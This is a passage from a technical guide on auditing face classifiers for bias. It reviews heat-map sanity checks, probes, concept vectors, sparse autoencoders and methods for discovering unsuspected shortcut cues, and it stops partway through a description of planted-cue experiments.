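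Nobody knew the true cue in this case, and the method does not identify the confounder. Eyebrow colour could be a less worrying explanation. Sarridis and colleagues suggested that the eyebrows were bright in their own blond-hair experiment because eyebrow colour is linked to hair colour. The eyebrows are also bright on the "Male" map, so the two maps would overlap even if one network used eyebrow colour and the other used eyebrow shape. Recolouring only the eyebrows would test this.

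Serianni and colleagues ran a related check for glasses, whose map had an overlap of 0.86 with "Male" despite a correlation of only 0.26. They trained new gender classifiers on faces with glasses and on faces without them. With glasses, the map for "Male" moved from the eyes to the mouth. This suggests that the original classifiers used different features in the same place, though the check used only new classifiers.

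### Cues with no location

Some cues, such as overall brightness, blur and fine texture, are spread over the whole picture, which makes them hard to identify from a heat map. If a classifier's score is the average brightness of N pixels, the gradient is 1/N at every pixel and the map is uniform. Heat-map software often rescales a map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour, which can make trivial unevenness look like an important region.

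To study such cues, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, divided pictures by frequency instead of position. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry overall brightness and broad shadows, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. The researchers removed one band of frequencies at a time from a pair of faces, turned the result back into pictures, and measured

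h_b = |s(j, k) − s(j_b, k_b)|,

where s(j, k) is a face recognition model's similarity score for faces j and k, and j_b and k_b are the same faces without band b. They then scaled the values so that they added up to 1 for each pair.

Researchers tested seven models on 24,000 pairs of photographs. Low frequencies mattered most for all groups, but in most models they mattered relatively more for African faces, while high frequencies mattered relatively more for Asian faces. In AdaFace, however, high frequencies mattered more for African faces than for the others. When the researchers trained a model without African faces, low frequencies became more important for African pairs, and accuracy on those pairs was 80.25%, compared with 92.92% for a model trained on all groups.

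This is evidence that the models process the groups' photographs differently, but not that the frequencies cause the errors. Nobody knew the true cue in advance, and the groups' photographs may differ in lighting or sharpness. The formula also ignores whether removing a band raised or lowered the similarity score. Huber and colleagues warn that models may behave unusually on altered pictures because their training included no such pictures.

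An auditor can apply the same idea to a face classifier by replacing the similarity score with the classifier's score. A simpler test is to blur or brighten every photograph by the same amount and count how many of the classifier's answers change in each group.

### Do heat maps work equally well for women and men?

If heat maps are less accurate for one group, an auditor may misjudge the causes of that group's errors. Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, using models that detect spoofing, such as someone holding a printed photograph up to a camera. They tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 53,827 pictures of men and 19,042 of women.

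They blacked out the 5% to 30% of each picture's pixels that were brightest on the heat map and measured how quickly the model's errors increased. If the map is good, errors should increase quickly. They also added those pixels to a black picture and measured how quickly the errors decreased. They summarized each test by the area under its error curve, after adjusting for the model's different starting error rates on women and men.

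The areas for women and men differed by 0.005 to 0.015. The largest differences were in the insertion test for a model trained only on women, where the Grad-CAM areas were 0.107 for women and 0.092 for men. Huber and colleagues concluded that the explanations were gender biased, but the direction of the bias sometimes differed between their two tests. For the model trained on both genders, the Grad-CAM maps scored better on women in the deletion test (0.109 against 0.104, where higher is better) and better on men in the insertion test (0.052 against 0.059, where lower is better).

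The study gives no confidence intervals for these small differences. The differences might come from the model rather than the heat maps, because black pixels may disrupt its answers more for one gender. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help separate the two explanations. If the gap between women and men is just as large with random deletion, the heat maps are probably not responsible.

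### Randomizing the model's weights

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the model has learned. To test for this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and redrew the maps at each step. If a map barely changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the real labels.

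Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks, but guided backpropagation failed. It sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, which produces clean, detailed maps. Those maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model. On a portrait, such a map would show crisp eyes and lips regardless of what the classifier relied on.

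With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in one example remained visible after the researchers had randomized many layers, because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture itself. But the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once. An auditor who displays the values without their signs could miss that change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to randomization.

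### Is the randomization check itself reliable?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a trained and a random network may give the same map because of the pictures used in the test. If a photograph contains one centred object, both networks' maps may highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore put two photographs side by side and trained a network to name the object in only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed the test, because the trained network's map highlighted the relevant photograph and the random network's map highlighted both. Cropped portraits have the same weakness, because the eyes and mouth stand out in almost any face.

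Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomizing only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, so if those earlier layers ignore the background, it should stay dark on an accurate map. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomization check, but it did better than plain gradients when they covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the model's output.

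Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the check with two new versions. One averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of a picture to reduce noise. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, which avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. No heat-map method was consistently best, and all changed less than the researchers would expect of a perfectly faithful method.

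Researchers still use the check, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it but notes that similarity can stay misleadingly high. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic, and reports that maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were given random weights. An auditor also cannot simply choose the method that did best in an earlier comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, a newer type of network.

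*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends running an interpretability analysis on both a trained network and randomized versions of it, then testing whether the results differ. For a face classifier, an auditor could compare the FaceX rankings. If the lips rank first in the random networks too, their rank is no evidence of what the classifier learned. If they rank first only in the trained network, the auditor has a reason to start editing the mouth.

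## Examining the model's internal representation

Lipstick, lip shape and a smile appear in the same place on a heat map, but the embedding may represent them separately. An auditor with access to the embedding can look for each with a probe, a concept vector or a sparse autoencoder.

### Probes

The auditor trains a probe on the embeddings of photographs labelled for a property, such as glasses, and then measures the probe's accuracy on new photographs. Accuracy well above chance shows that the network encodes the property, at least for photographs like those tested.

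Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, probed FaceNet and ArcFace, two face recognition networks trained only to tell people apart. The probe was a neural network, trained and tested on photographs of different people. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which weights "yes" and "no" cases equally, so guessing scores 50%.

| CelebA label | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
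| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Blurry | 74.3% | 68.2% |

The probe exceeded 90% accuracy on 39 of the study's 113 labels from CelebA and LFW, and on another 35 only when the researchers kept the most confident half of its predictions. Hairstyle, beards and accessories were among the easiest properties to read, although a recognition network should ignore them.

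The probe did poorly on lighting, scoring 76.0% for harsh lighting on FaceNet's embeddings and 61.3% on ArcFace's. Yet earlier studies reviewed by Terhörst and colleagues had found information about lighting and head pose in face embeddings. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a property is absent. The pattern may be too complex for the probe, or the probe may have had too few training photographs. On ArcFace's embeddings, the probe scored 98.4% for "Male" with CelebA photographs but only 83.9% with LFW photographs, where it had far less training data. Both scores came from the same network's embeddings, so the difference must come from the photographs, the labels or the probe.

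A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than the property it was trained to predict. Lipstick and "Male" have a correlation of −0.789 in CelebA, and each label applies to roughly half the photographs. Guessing the lipstick label from sex alone would therefore give a balanced accuracy of about (1 + 0.789)/2, or 89%. The probe's 92.8% is only slightly better. An auditor should test the probe on women alone to find out whether the embedding records lipstick itself.

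Another problem is that a powerful probe may compute a property that the network never made explicit. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a control for this, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels reflects its capacity to memorise.

### Encoding without use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that even a well-controlled probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that the later layers never use.

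*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 80% to 83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

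Much of the information came from an earlier stage of training. The models started with word representations learned from other text. When the researchers started from random ones instead, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. Many face classifiers also start from a network trained for another purpose, so a probe may detect information learned in that earlier training. An auditor could adapt the experiment by training a smile detector only on faces without lipstick and then probing it for lipstick.

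Face recognition networks seem to use some of the information about sex that they encode. *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition* (2020) reduced the gender information in the embeddings of two networks, and both became worse at verifying identity. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) used only the similarity scores from commercial products. Removing the components that grouped people by race and gender also made it harder to separate matching pairs from non-matching ones.

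If a direction in the embedding carries information about both sex and jaw shape, removing it deletes both, and the loss of accuracy could come from losing the information about the jaw. The size of the loss is also hard to compare between studies because, as *TEMPER* (2026) points out, they used different data and different methods for recovering the removed property.

### InsideBias

Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020), in *InsideBias*, made an early attempt to detect bias from the strength of a network's internal responses. They trained gender classifiers on 18,000 photographs, either balanced between three broad ethnic groups or with 90% from one group. For each layer, they averaged each filter's output over the picture and took the largest average, λ. They then compared the groups with

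Λ = min λ(g) / max λ(g),

where λ(g) is the value for group g. A ratio of 1 means that the layer responds equally strongly to all groups.

On just 15 faces, the last convolutional layer had ratios of 0.69 to 0.90 in the six classifiers trained on skewed data, and 0.93 and 0.99 in the two trained on balanced data. All eight classified every face correctly with almost complete confidence, so the difference didn't show in their answers.

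Eight models are too few to establish a cut-off between 0.90 and 0.93, and the ratio was a poor guide to the size of the error gap. The classifier with the lowest ratio, 0.69, had a gap of 1.8 percentage points between its best and worst groups on 18,000 test photographs. The classifier with the largest gap, 4.3 points, had a ratio of 0.82. Serna and colleagues also did not change the activations to see whether the models' answers changed. A low ratio is therefore a reason to test a model on more faces from each group, but it does not measure unfairness.

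### Concept vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that brings in the network's output. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, needs example pictures of a concept, a set of random pictures, and access to the network's gradients. For lipstick, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Run both sets of pictures through the network and record the numbers z at a chosen layer.
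2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the lipstick pictures.
3. For each face in a category, such as "female", compute how the category's raw score h changes for a tiny step along v:

S(z) = lim [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z) · v, as ε approaches 0.

4. Compute the share of these faces for which the change is positive:

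TCAV = (number of faces with S(z) > 0) / (number of faces).

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "lipstick" would raise the "female" score for 90% of the faces. This is better evidence that the network uses the concept than a probe's accuracy is, because the calculation includes everything the network does after the chosen layer. But the TCAV score doesn't show how large the effect is, or what a larger step would do.

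The TCAV score is particularly uninformative for the final embedding. If the last layer computes a weighted sum h(z) = w · z, the gradient is w for every face, so S(z) is always w · v. The TCAV score is therefore either 0 or 1, and it is 1 whenever w · v is positive, even if w · v is negligible. An auditor working at this layer should report w · v itself and compare it with the values for random directions.

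Any two sets of pictures will yield some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This filters out directions that depend on the choice of random pictures, but a direction that passes can still consistently represent the wrong thing. When they used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. Similarly, if most of the lipstick examples have long hair, the vector will partly represent hair. Kim and colleagues also describe relative vectors, which separate two chosen sets of pictures. Comparing long-haired women with and without lipstick would be better than comparing lipstick pictures with random ones.

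They tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. The training pictures showed zebras, cabs or cucumbers, with captions that sometimes named the wrong object. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each had relied on the caption, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who judged the networks from heat maps identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, lipstick is much harder to separate from the other things that accompany it than a printed word is from a picture of a cab.

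Kim and colleagues found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the category "apron" in two general-purpose image networks, though neither network had gender as a category. They could test for this link because they already suspected it, so the method is less helpful with cues the auditor has not thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of suspected concepts, but it does need many embeddings, often millions. It rewrites each embedding as thousands of unnamed features, only a few of which are active for any one face. The embedding is rewritten because a single number in it may respond to several unrelated patterns, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains in applying the method to an image classifier.

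Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives the standard objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖Wa + b − z‖² + 2λ‖a‖₁.

Here z is the embedding, a is the list of non-negative feature activations, and b is a constant. Each column of W is the direction that one feature adds to the embedding. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of z. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

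Someone then has to name each feature, usually by looking at the photographs that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of them show baseball caps, the autoencoder has found a direction associated with caps. This does not prove that the network uses the direction, and the name may be wrong.

### FaceMINT

Rot and Grm first tried this on face recognition networks in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In *FaceMINT* (2025), Rot, Jutreša and colleagues turned the method into a software library and tested it on the convolutional network AdaFace and the transformer SwinFace. Their autoencoders rewrote each embedding of 512 numbers using 65,536 possible features.

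There were far too many features to inspect, so the researchers sampled 200 from each autoencoder, leaving out those that were active for very many or very few photographs. Two examiners looked at up to 256 photographs per feature and counted a feature as interpretable only if they agreed on its meaning. Relatively few were interpretable by this standard. The 16 published examples include features for infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses and "young male Asians".

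Some names were more convincing than others. In a survey of 89 people who described the photographs in their own words, 97.7% gave a description matching "infants", but only 24.7% gave one matching "squinting" and 16.9% one matching "large forehead".

Rot and colleagues also edited photographs and measured how the features' activations changed. Removing beards from 16 photographs reduced the average activation of the "older men, beards" feature from 1.67 to 0.00. Removing the bindi, a forehead decoration, from 62 photographs reduced the corresponding feature's average from 1.73 to 0.39. These results support the names as descriptions of what the features encode, but they don't show whether the classifier uses the features, because the researchers edited the photographs rather than the features themselves.

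They also concluded that the edits had usually switched off only the intended feature, because the number of active features fell by about one. But the number would also fall by one if 50 features switched off and 49 others switched on. The original and edited embeddings had average cosine similarities of only 0.58 to 0.88, where 1 means the same direction, so the edits may have changed many features.

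### SCOUT

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) automated the naming of features and changed the features directly in the embedding. They used four face recognition models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, with different training data and objectives. For each model, they trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on about 17 million embeddings.

To find a feature for a concept such as baldness, they had CLIP rank the training photographs. They took the 1,024 that best matched descriptions such as "bald person" and the 1,024 that matched least. For each feature n, they computed its selectivity,

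s = r⁺ − r⁻,

where r⁺ is the share of the bald photographs in which the feature is active and r⁻ is the share of the others. A feature active in 90% of the bald photographs and 5% of the others would have a selectivity of 0.85. They kept the ten most selective features and then discarded any for which CLIP saw the concept in fewer than 80% of the 10,000 photographs that activated it most.

To change an embedding z of length 1, they added a multiple of the feature's direction d, also of length 1, and rescaled the result:

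z′(α) = (z + αd) / ‖z + αd‖.

A separate decoder network then generated a face from z′, and CLIP scored how bald it looked from 0 to 1, using different descriptions from those used to select the feature. At α = 0.4, the average score over 100 faces rose by 0.283 to 0.527, depending on the recognition model. For four other concepts, two independently trained decoders both showed the intended change, so it is less likely to be an artifact of one decoder. However, CLIP both selected the features and scored the results, so if it confuses baldness with old age, for instance, the error could affect both steps.

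The changes hardly affected identity matching. Todorov and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it wrongly matched 1% of pairs of different people, then altered one embedding in each pair with α = 1. The most disruptive of the 8,192 features raised the share of missed matches by at most 0.50 percentage points.

It would be easy to read this as proof that the models encode baldness without using it. But the geometry explains much of the result. If d is perpendicular to z, as it nearly is for most directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the similarity between the old and new embeddings is

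1 / √(1 + α²),

which is 0.93 for α = 0.4 and 0.71 for α = 1, whatever the feature represents. Two photographs of the same person with a similarity of 0.6 would typically drop to about 0.42. In FaceMINT, the recognition thresholds were only 0.20 and 0.25. Most pairs may simply have had similarity to spare.

| | FaceMINT | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition models | 2 | 4 |
| Features per autoencoder | 65,536 | 8,192 |
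| Source of the names | Two examiners | CLIP and written descriptions |
| What the researchers changed | The photograph | The embedding |
| What they measured | The feature's activation | The reconstructed face and identity matching |

SCOUT's smaller autoencoders also leave out more of the embedding than FaceMINT's do. The cosine similarity between the original embedding and its reconstruction was between 0.77 and 0.83 for SCOUT's autoencoders and almost 1 for FaceMINT's in the same comparison. Squaring SCOUT's values suggests that 31% to 41% of the embedding's squared length lies outside the reconstruction. An auditor who finds no lipstick feature in such an autoencoder therefore cannot conclude that the network does not encode lipstick.

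Neither study tested a face classifier. SCOUT shows that a feature can change how a reconstructed face looks, but a gender classifier's output depends on different layers and a different threshold.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

Critics object that two autoencoders trained on the same embeddings can return different features if they start from different random numbers. Dorrell's analysis helps to explain why. With an unrealistically large number of features, the training problem can be written so that every local optimum is also a global one, but ordinary autoencoders have no such guarantee. The features also depend on how many the researcher allows. A larger autoencoder might split "lipstick" into "red lipstick" and "pink lipstick", and an auditor who switched off only "red lipstick" would underestimate the effect of lipstick.

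One reply is to train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. FaceMINT found several of the same concepts in two networks with different training data, and SCOUT found a baldness feature in all four of its models. These concepts are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run. But these results don't show that retraining an autoencoder on the same network would produce the same directions, and SCOUT does not report that check.

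Autoencoders can also find features that look interpretable in networks with random weights. Photographs of people in baseball caps resemble one another, and a random network preserves some of that resemblance, so a "cap" feature may reflect the photographs rather than anything the network learned. Defenders can answer that a recognisable feature is only a hypothesis, which an intervention must test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network with random versions, which would show how many features depend on training. Neither FaceMINT nor SCOUT reports this comparison.

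Sparse autoencoders have often given weak practical results. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, review studies of language models in which autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, or in which switching features off was ineffective. In their own experiments, they tried to remove information about gender from CLIP's embeddings of CelebA photographs. They then measured how far the mix of women and men in pictures retrieved by hair colour differed from the mix in the whole collection, where 0 means no difference. They also measured how well CLIP still recognised hair colour in the group on which it did worst, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

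| Change to the embedding | Difference in gender mix | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Switch off gender features and reconstruct | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove a gender direction | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Remove a blended gender direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The usual method, switching features off, left CLIP almost unable to recognise hair colour in the worst-performing group. When the researchers chose the features with a probe instead, the gender mix became more skewed than before, at 0.260. Part of the damage may come from replacing the embedding with an imperfect reconstruction.

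Bărbălau and colleagues reply that the fault lies in how people use autoencoders. Their alternative combines the weights that determine when the gender features become active into one direction v, and removes that direction from the original embedding:

z′ = z − v(v · z) / (v · v).

The blended version, which adjusts v to protect hair colour, reduced the skew by about 30% while preserving almost all of the original performance. However, an older method that uses no autoencoder did slightly better, reaching 0.071 compared with 0.079 for the blended version. CLIP scores also failed to identify the relevant features, which is a reason for caution about SCOUT's automatic naming, although SCOUT uses those scores differently.

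Dorrell replies that some odd features result from the autoencoder's objective and are weak evidence about the network, so researchers can learn to recognise them. The analysis yields conditions that the features of a well-fitted autoencoder must satisfy. Real autoencoders satisfied these conditions on their training data but increasingly violated them on data less like it. An autoencoder trained on celebrity photographs may therefore be unreliable on passport photographs, even if its features have sensible names.

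### Changing a feature inside the audited model

To find out whether a face classifier's error gap depends on a feature, an auditor needs to change the feature inside that classifier and measure its output separately for each group. The direction d can come from a probe, a concept vector or an autoencoder. For a group g, the average change in score is

Δ(g) = average over faces in g of [h(z + αd) − h(z)],

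where h is the rest of the classifier. The auditor should also count the changed answers, because the two measures can differ. If h is a weighted sum, the same step changes every raw score by the same amount, α(w · d). But suppose that this step lowers the score by 1, and that 4% of women in group A and 20% in group B are less than 1 above the threshold for "female". The step then adds 4 percentage points of errors in group A and 20 in group B, although the feature has the same effect on everyone's score.

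A smaller gap is not enough to show that an intervention has helped. The lipstick classifier from the invented example mislabels 5% of women in group A and 40% in group B. Setting its lipstick feature to 1 for everyone removes the gap because the classifier then labels everyone female, including the men. Setting the feature to 0 also removes the gap, because the classifier then mislabels every woman. The auditor therefore has to report the error rates for women and men in each group, as well as the difference between groups.

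Two controls make the result easier to interpret. Steps of the same length in random directions show how much the errors change simply because the embedding has become unusual. Probes for hair length, age and smiling, applied before and after the step, show whether the step also changes those properties. The step should be no larger than the differences between real faces.

The auditor can then test whether the feature explains the classifier's response to a change in the photograph. Suppose that removing lipstick from a woman's picture lowers her "female" score from 0.9 to 0.5. The auditor runs the edited picture again but restores the lipstick feature inside the network to its value from the original picture. If the score returns to 0.85, most of the effect of the edit passes through that feature. If it stays near 0.5, the classifier is responding to the edit in some other way, and the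 feature does not explain the error.

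## Looking for cues that nobody suspected

Most of the tests described so far require the auditor to name a cue first. An auditor has to think of lipstick before editing the lips in a photograph, training a lipstick probe or collecting examples for a concept vector. If a classifier relies on a cue that isn't on the auditor's list, all these tests can give reassuring results.

Accuracy figures may not reveal the problem either, since a shortcut often works on the test photographs too. One classifier described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

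Several methods are meant to find new cues rather than test ones someone has already named. A person still has to interpret the results, and a proposed cue is only a candidate until changing it changes the classifier's output.

### Clustering the classifier's errors

Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *UDIS*, looked for groups of similar photographs on which a model does badly. Their program groups the test photographs by embedding, starting with one photograph per cluster and repeatedly merging the most similar clusters. It keeps the clusters on which the model's accuracy is below two thirds of its overall accuracy. The auditor sees the photographs and heat maps for each cluster it keeps, next to a similar cluster on which the model does well.

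One audit used heat maps to examine a smile detector that was trained on CelebA and was 92% accurate. In one low-accuracy cluster of images, the heat maps highlighted an artefact above the person's head, and in another they highlighted the area around the collarbone. Few auditors would have listed either as a cue to test. However, the comparison cluster for the first case contained a similar artefact, and its heat maps highlighted the mouth, so the artefact alone doesn't explain the errors. Nobody edited it out to see whether the detector's answers changed.

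In a second experiment, the researchers selected training photographs so that black hair predicted smiling. The heat maps for the worst clusters highlighted the area around the hair. Another cluster contained people in hats, who probably tend to be labeled in CelebA as not having black hair. This is better evidence for the method, although the researchers knew which cue they had planted when they read the maps.

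Some clusters will look bad by chance. A cluster can have as few as five photographs, and when the overall accuracy is 92%, the cut-off is about 61%. Two errors in five photographs give an accuracy of 60%, just below the cut-off. If each photograph has an 8% chance of an error, a cluster of five has a 5.4% chance of at least two errors, so about 11 of 200 such clusters would fall below the cut-off. An auditor can check a suspicious cluster by finding new photographs with similar embeddings and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them.

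Krishnakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses cues that improve accuracy on the test photographs. If nearly all the women in the test set wear lipstick, a classifier that relies on lipstick makes few errors for the method to cluster.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use errors differently. They break the classifier's internal numbers for small patches of a picture into about ten recurring patterns, then work out which patterns would have to change to correct each error. Their score for pattern k is

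S_k = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

For a "blond" category, E_FN measures how often a correction switches the pattern on in blond people the classifier missed, and E_FP measures how often a correction switches it off in people wrongly called blond. The rationale is that a missed blond person already has blond hair, so the missing pattern is probably a shortcut. This reasoning is less convincing for someone with dark blond hair, because the correction may strengthen the hair-colour pattern itself.

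On pictures of birds, patterns that scored above 0.55 reliably showed the background, which was the known shortcut. The result was less clear for a classifier of hair colour in CelebA face photos, where the shortcut was gender. Counting only statistically significant correlations, the flagged patterns had an average correlation of 0.16 with the gender label, compared with 0.12 for other patterns, and no correlation exceeded 0.4. Yet suppressing the top-ranked patterns raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 10.4 percentage points. These patterns affected the classifier's answers but didn't simply represent gender, and an auditor would still have to work out what they did represent.

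### Training a classifier to separate the groups

An auditor can also search a collection of photographs for anything a model could use to tell two groups apart. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed most of the information from photographs and trained networks to predict gender labels from what remained. If a network still does better than chance, what remained must differ between the labels.

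The table gives their results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The measure, AUC, is the chance that the network gives a higher "female" score to a random picture labelled female than to a random one labelled male, so guessing gives 50%.

| What the network could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person, without the background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
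| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Average colour helps predict gender because many of the men appear on grassy sports fields and many of the women in close-up. Meister and colleagues conclude that a model's "gender" output may amount to a guess about who is likely to be holding an umbrella or running.

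The experiment did not use cropped portraits, which leave out most of the background, so its figures do not transfer to a typical face classifier. The figures also describe the image collection rather than any particular product. A classifier trained on COCO could use average colour, but the experiment doesn't show that one does.

To apply the idea to a particular face classifier, an auditor could train a second network to predict which women the classifier mislabels, using only the background, the silhouette or a few blurred blocks of colour. If average colour alone predicts the errors, lighting and camera settings may be contributing to them. The second network would need many errors to learn from, and the 16 Black women whom Kairos mislabelled in the audit by Owens and colleagues would be far too few.

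### Generators trained on the classifier's output

An ordinary image generator may never vary the feature that a classifier relies on. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, introduced StylEx, which includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, and the generator uses that list and the classifier's output to rebuild the photograph as x′. Besides penalising visible differences between x and x′, the training penalises

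D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)],

which measures how much the classifier's output C changes between the two. The generator therefore has to reproduce the details that affect the classifier, even if a person would not miss them.

A search then looks for the generator's most influential settings. For the answer "female", it works as follows:

1. Take faces that the classifier labels male.
2. Change each of the generator's settings in turn, up and down, and record the change in the raw "female" score.
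3. Select the setting and direction with the largest average increase.
4. Remove the faces whose scores rose by more than a chosen amount, and repeat with the rest.

Because of the last step, the search can find cues that matter only for some faces. The researchers applied it to seven classifiers, two of them for faces. For both the perceived-gender and the perceived-age classifier, each of the top four settings changed much the same visible feature across faces and moved the score in the intended direction. The search did not need a list of features, and the edited faces show how a feature has to change to move the score, which a heat map can't show.

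As with other generated faces, one setting may alter several features at once, such as eyebrows and eye makeup. The search also ranks settings by their effect on the score, so it may return legitimate cues first. An auditor studying an error gap could start with the women whom the classifier mislabels and compare the top settings for each group. But training the generator requires gradients from the classifier, which a commercial product normally doesn't provide.

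### Captions and language models

The newest methods describe pictures in words and look for descriptions that are unusually common. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, did this for vision-language models that rank pictures by how well they fit a phrase. One model writes a caption for every picture, and a language model extracts features such as "smiling" or "black shirt". After merging synonyms, the program computes

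Δ(e) = (share of top-ranked pictures with feature e) − (share of all pictures with feature e).

AIMv2, one of the tested models, over-represented smiling faces among the FairFace pictures it ranked highest for "good". For "person", it over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling faces by 12.3. When the researchers repeated the "person" test on another collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, although some were much weaker.

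They also planted a cue by turning half of a set of television pictures grey and ranking the set for the word "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, and the program identified "black-and-white" as the most biased feature.

The captions may themselves be biased. Parent and colleagues show that, on average,

Δ_observed = (α − β) × Δ_true,

where α is the share of pictures with the feature in which the captioning model mentions it, and β is the share of pictures without the feature in which it does so wrongly. As long as α is larger than β, the direction of the result is right. But the formula assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the whole collection.

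This can fail when the captioning model mentions a feature more often for one group than for another. Suppose half of all women and half of all men are smiling, and the captioning model mentions 80% of the women's smiles but only 40% of the men's. In a collection with equal numbers of women and men, 30% of the captions mention a smile. If 90% of the top-ranked pictures show women, 38% of the captions in that set mention one. The program would report that smiling is over-represented by 8 percentage points, although it is equally common in both sets. Repeating the test on new photographs with the same captioning model would not reveal the mistake.

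SPELUNKA starts from top-ranked pictures rather than errors. Earlier tools such as Domino describe a classifier's failures in words, but Parent and colleagues point out that they need correct labels. An auditor with labels could combine the two approaches by comparing the captions of women the classifier mislabels with those of women it labels correctly. This comparison can reveal cues such as hats and smiles, but not traces of compression, which don't appear in captions.

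### Do explanations reveal a planted cue?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether an auditor who looks at explanations without knowing what to look for would notice that something is wrong. They planted cues in the training pictures, which were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

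They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training pictures of one category. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they computed

score = P(model answers j once the cue is present | it did not answer j before),

where j is the category with the planted cue. If a tag marks "pre-puberty", a score of 0.85 means that adding it changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 85% of the X-rays that the model had put in another category. The researchers counted a model as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and category.

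They then compared heat maps using three measures:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) takes a model that relies on the cue and a picture that contains it, and compares the heat map with an ideal one that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the two kinds of model on a picture without the cue. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has no pictures with the cue would see nothing unusual.
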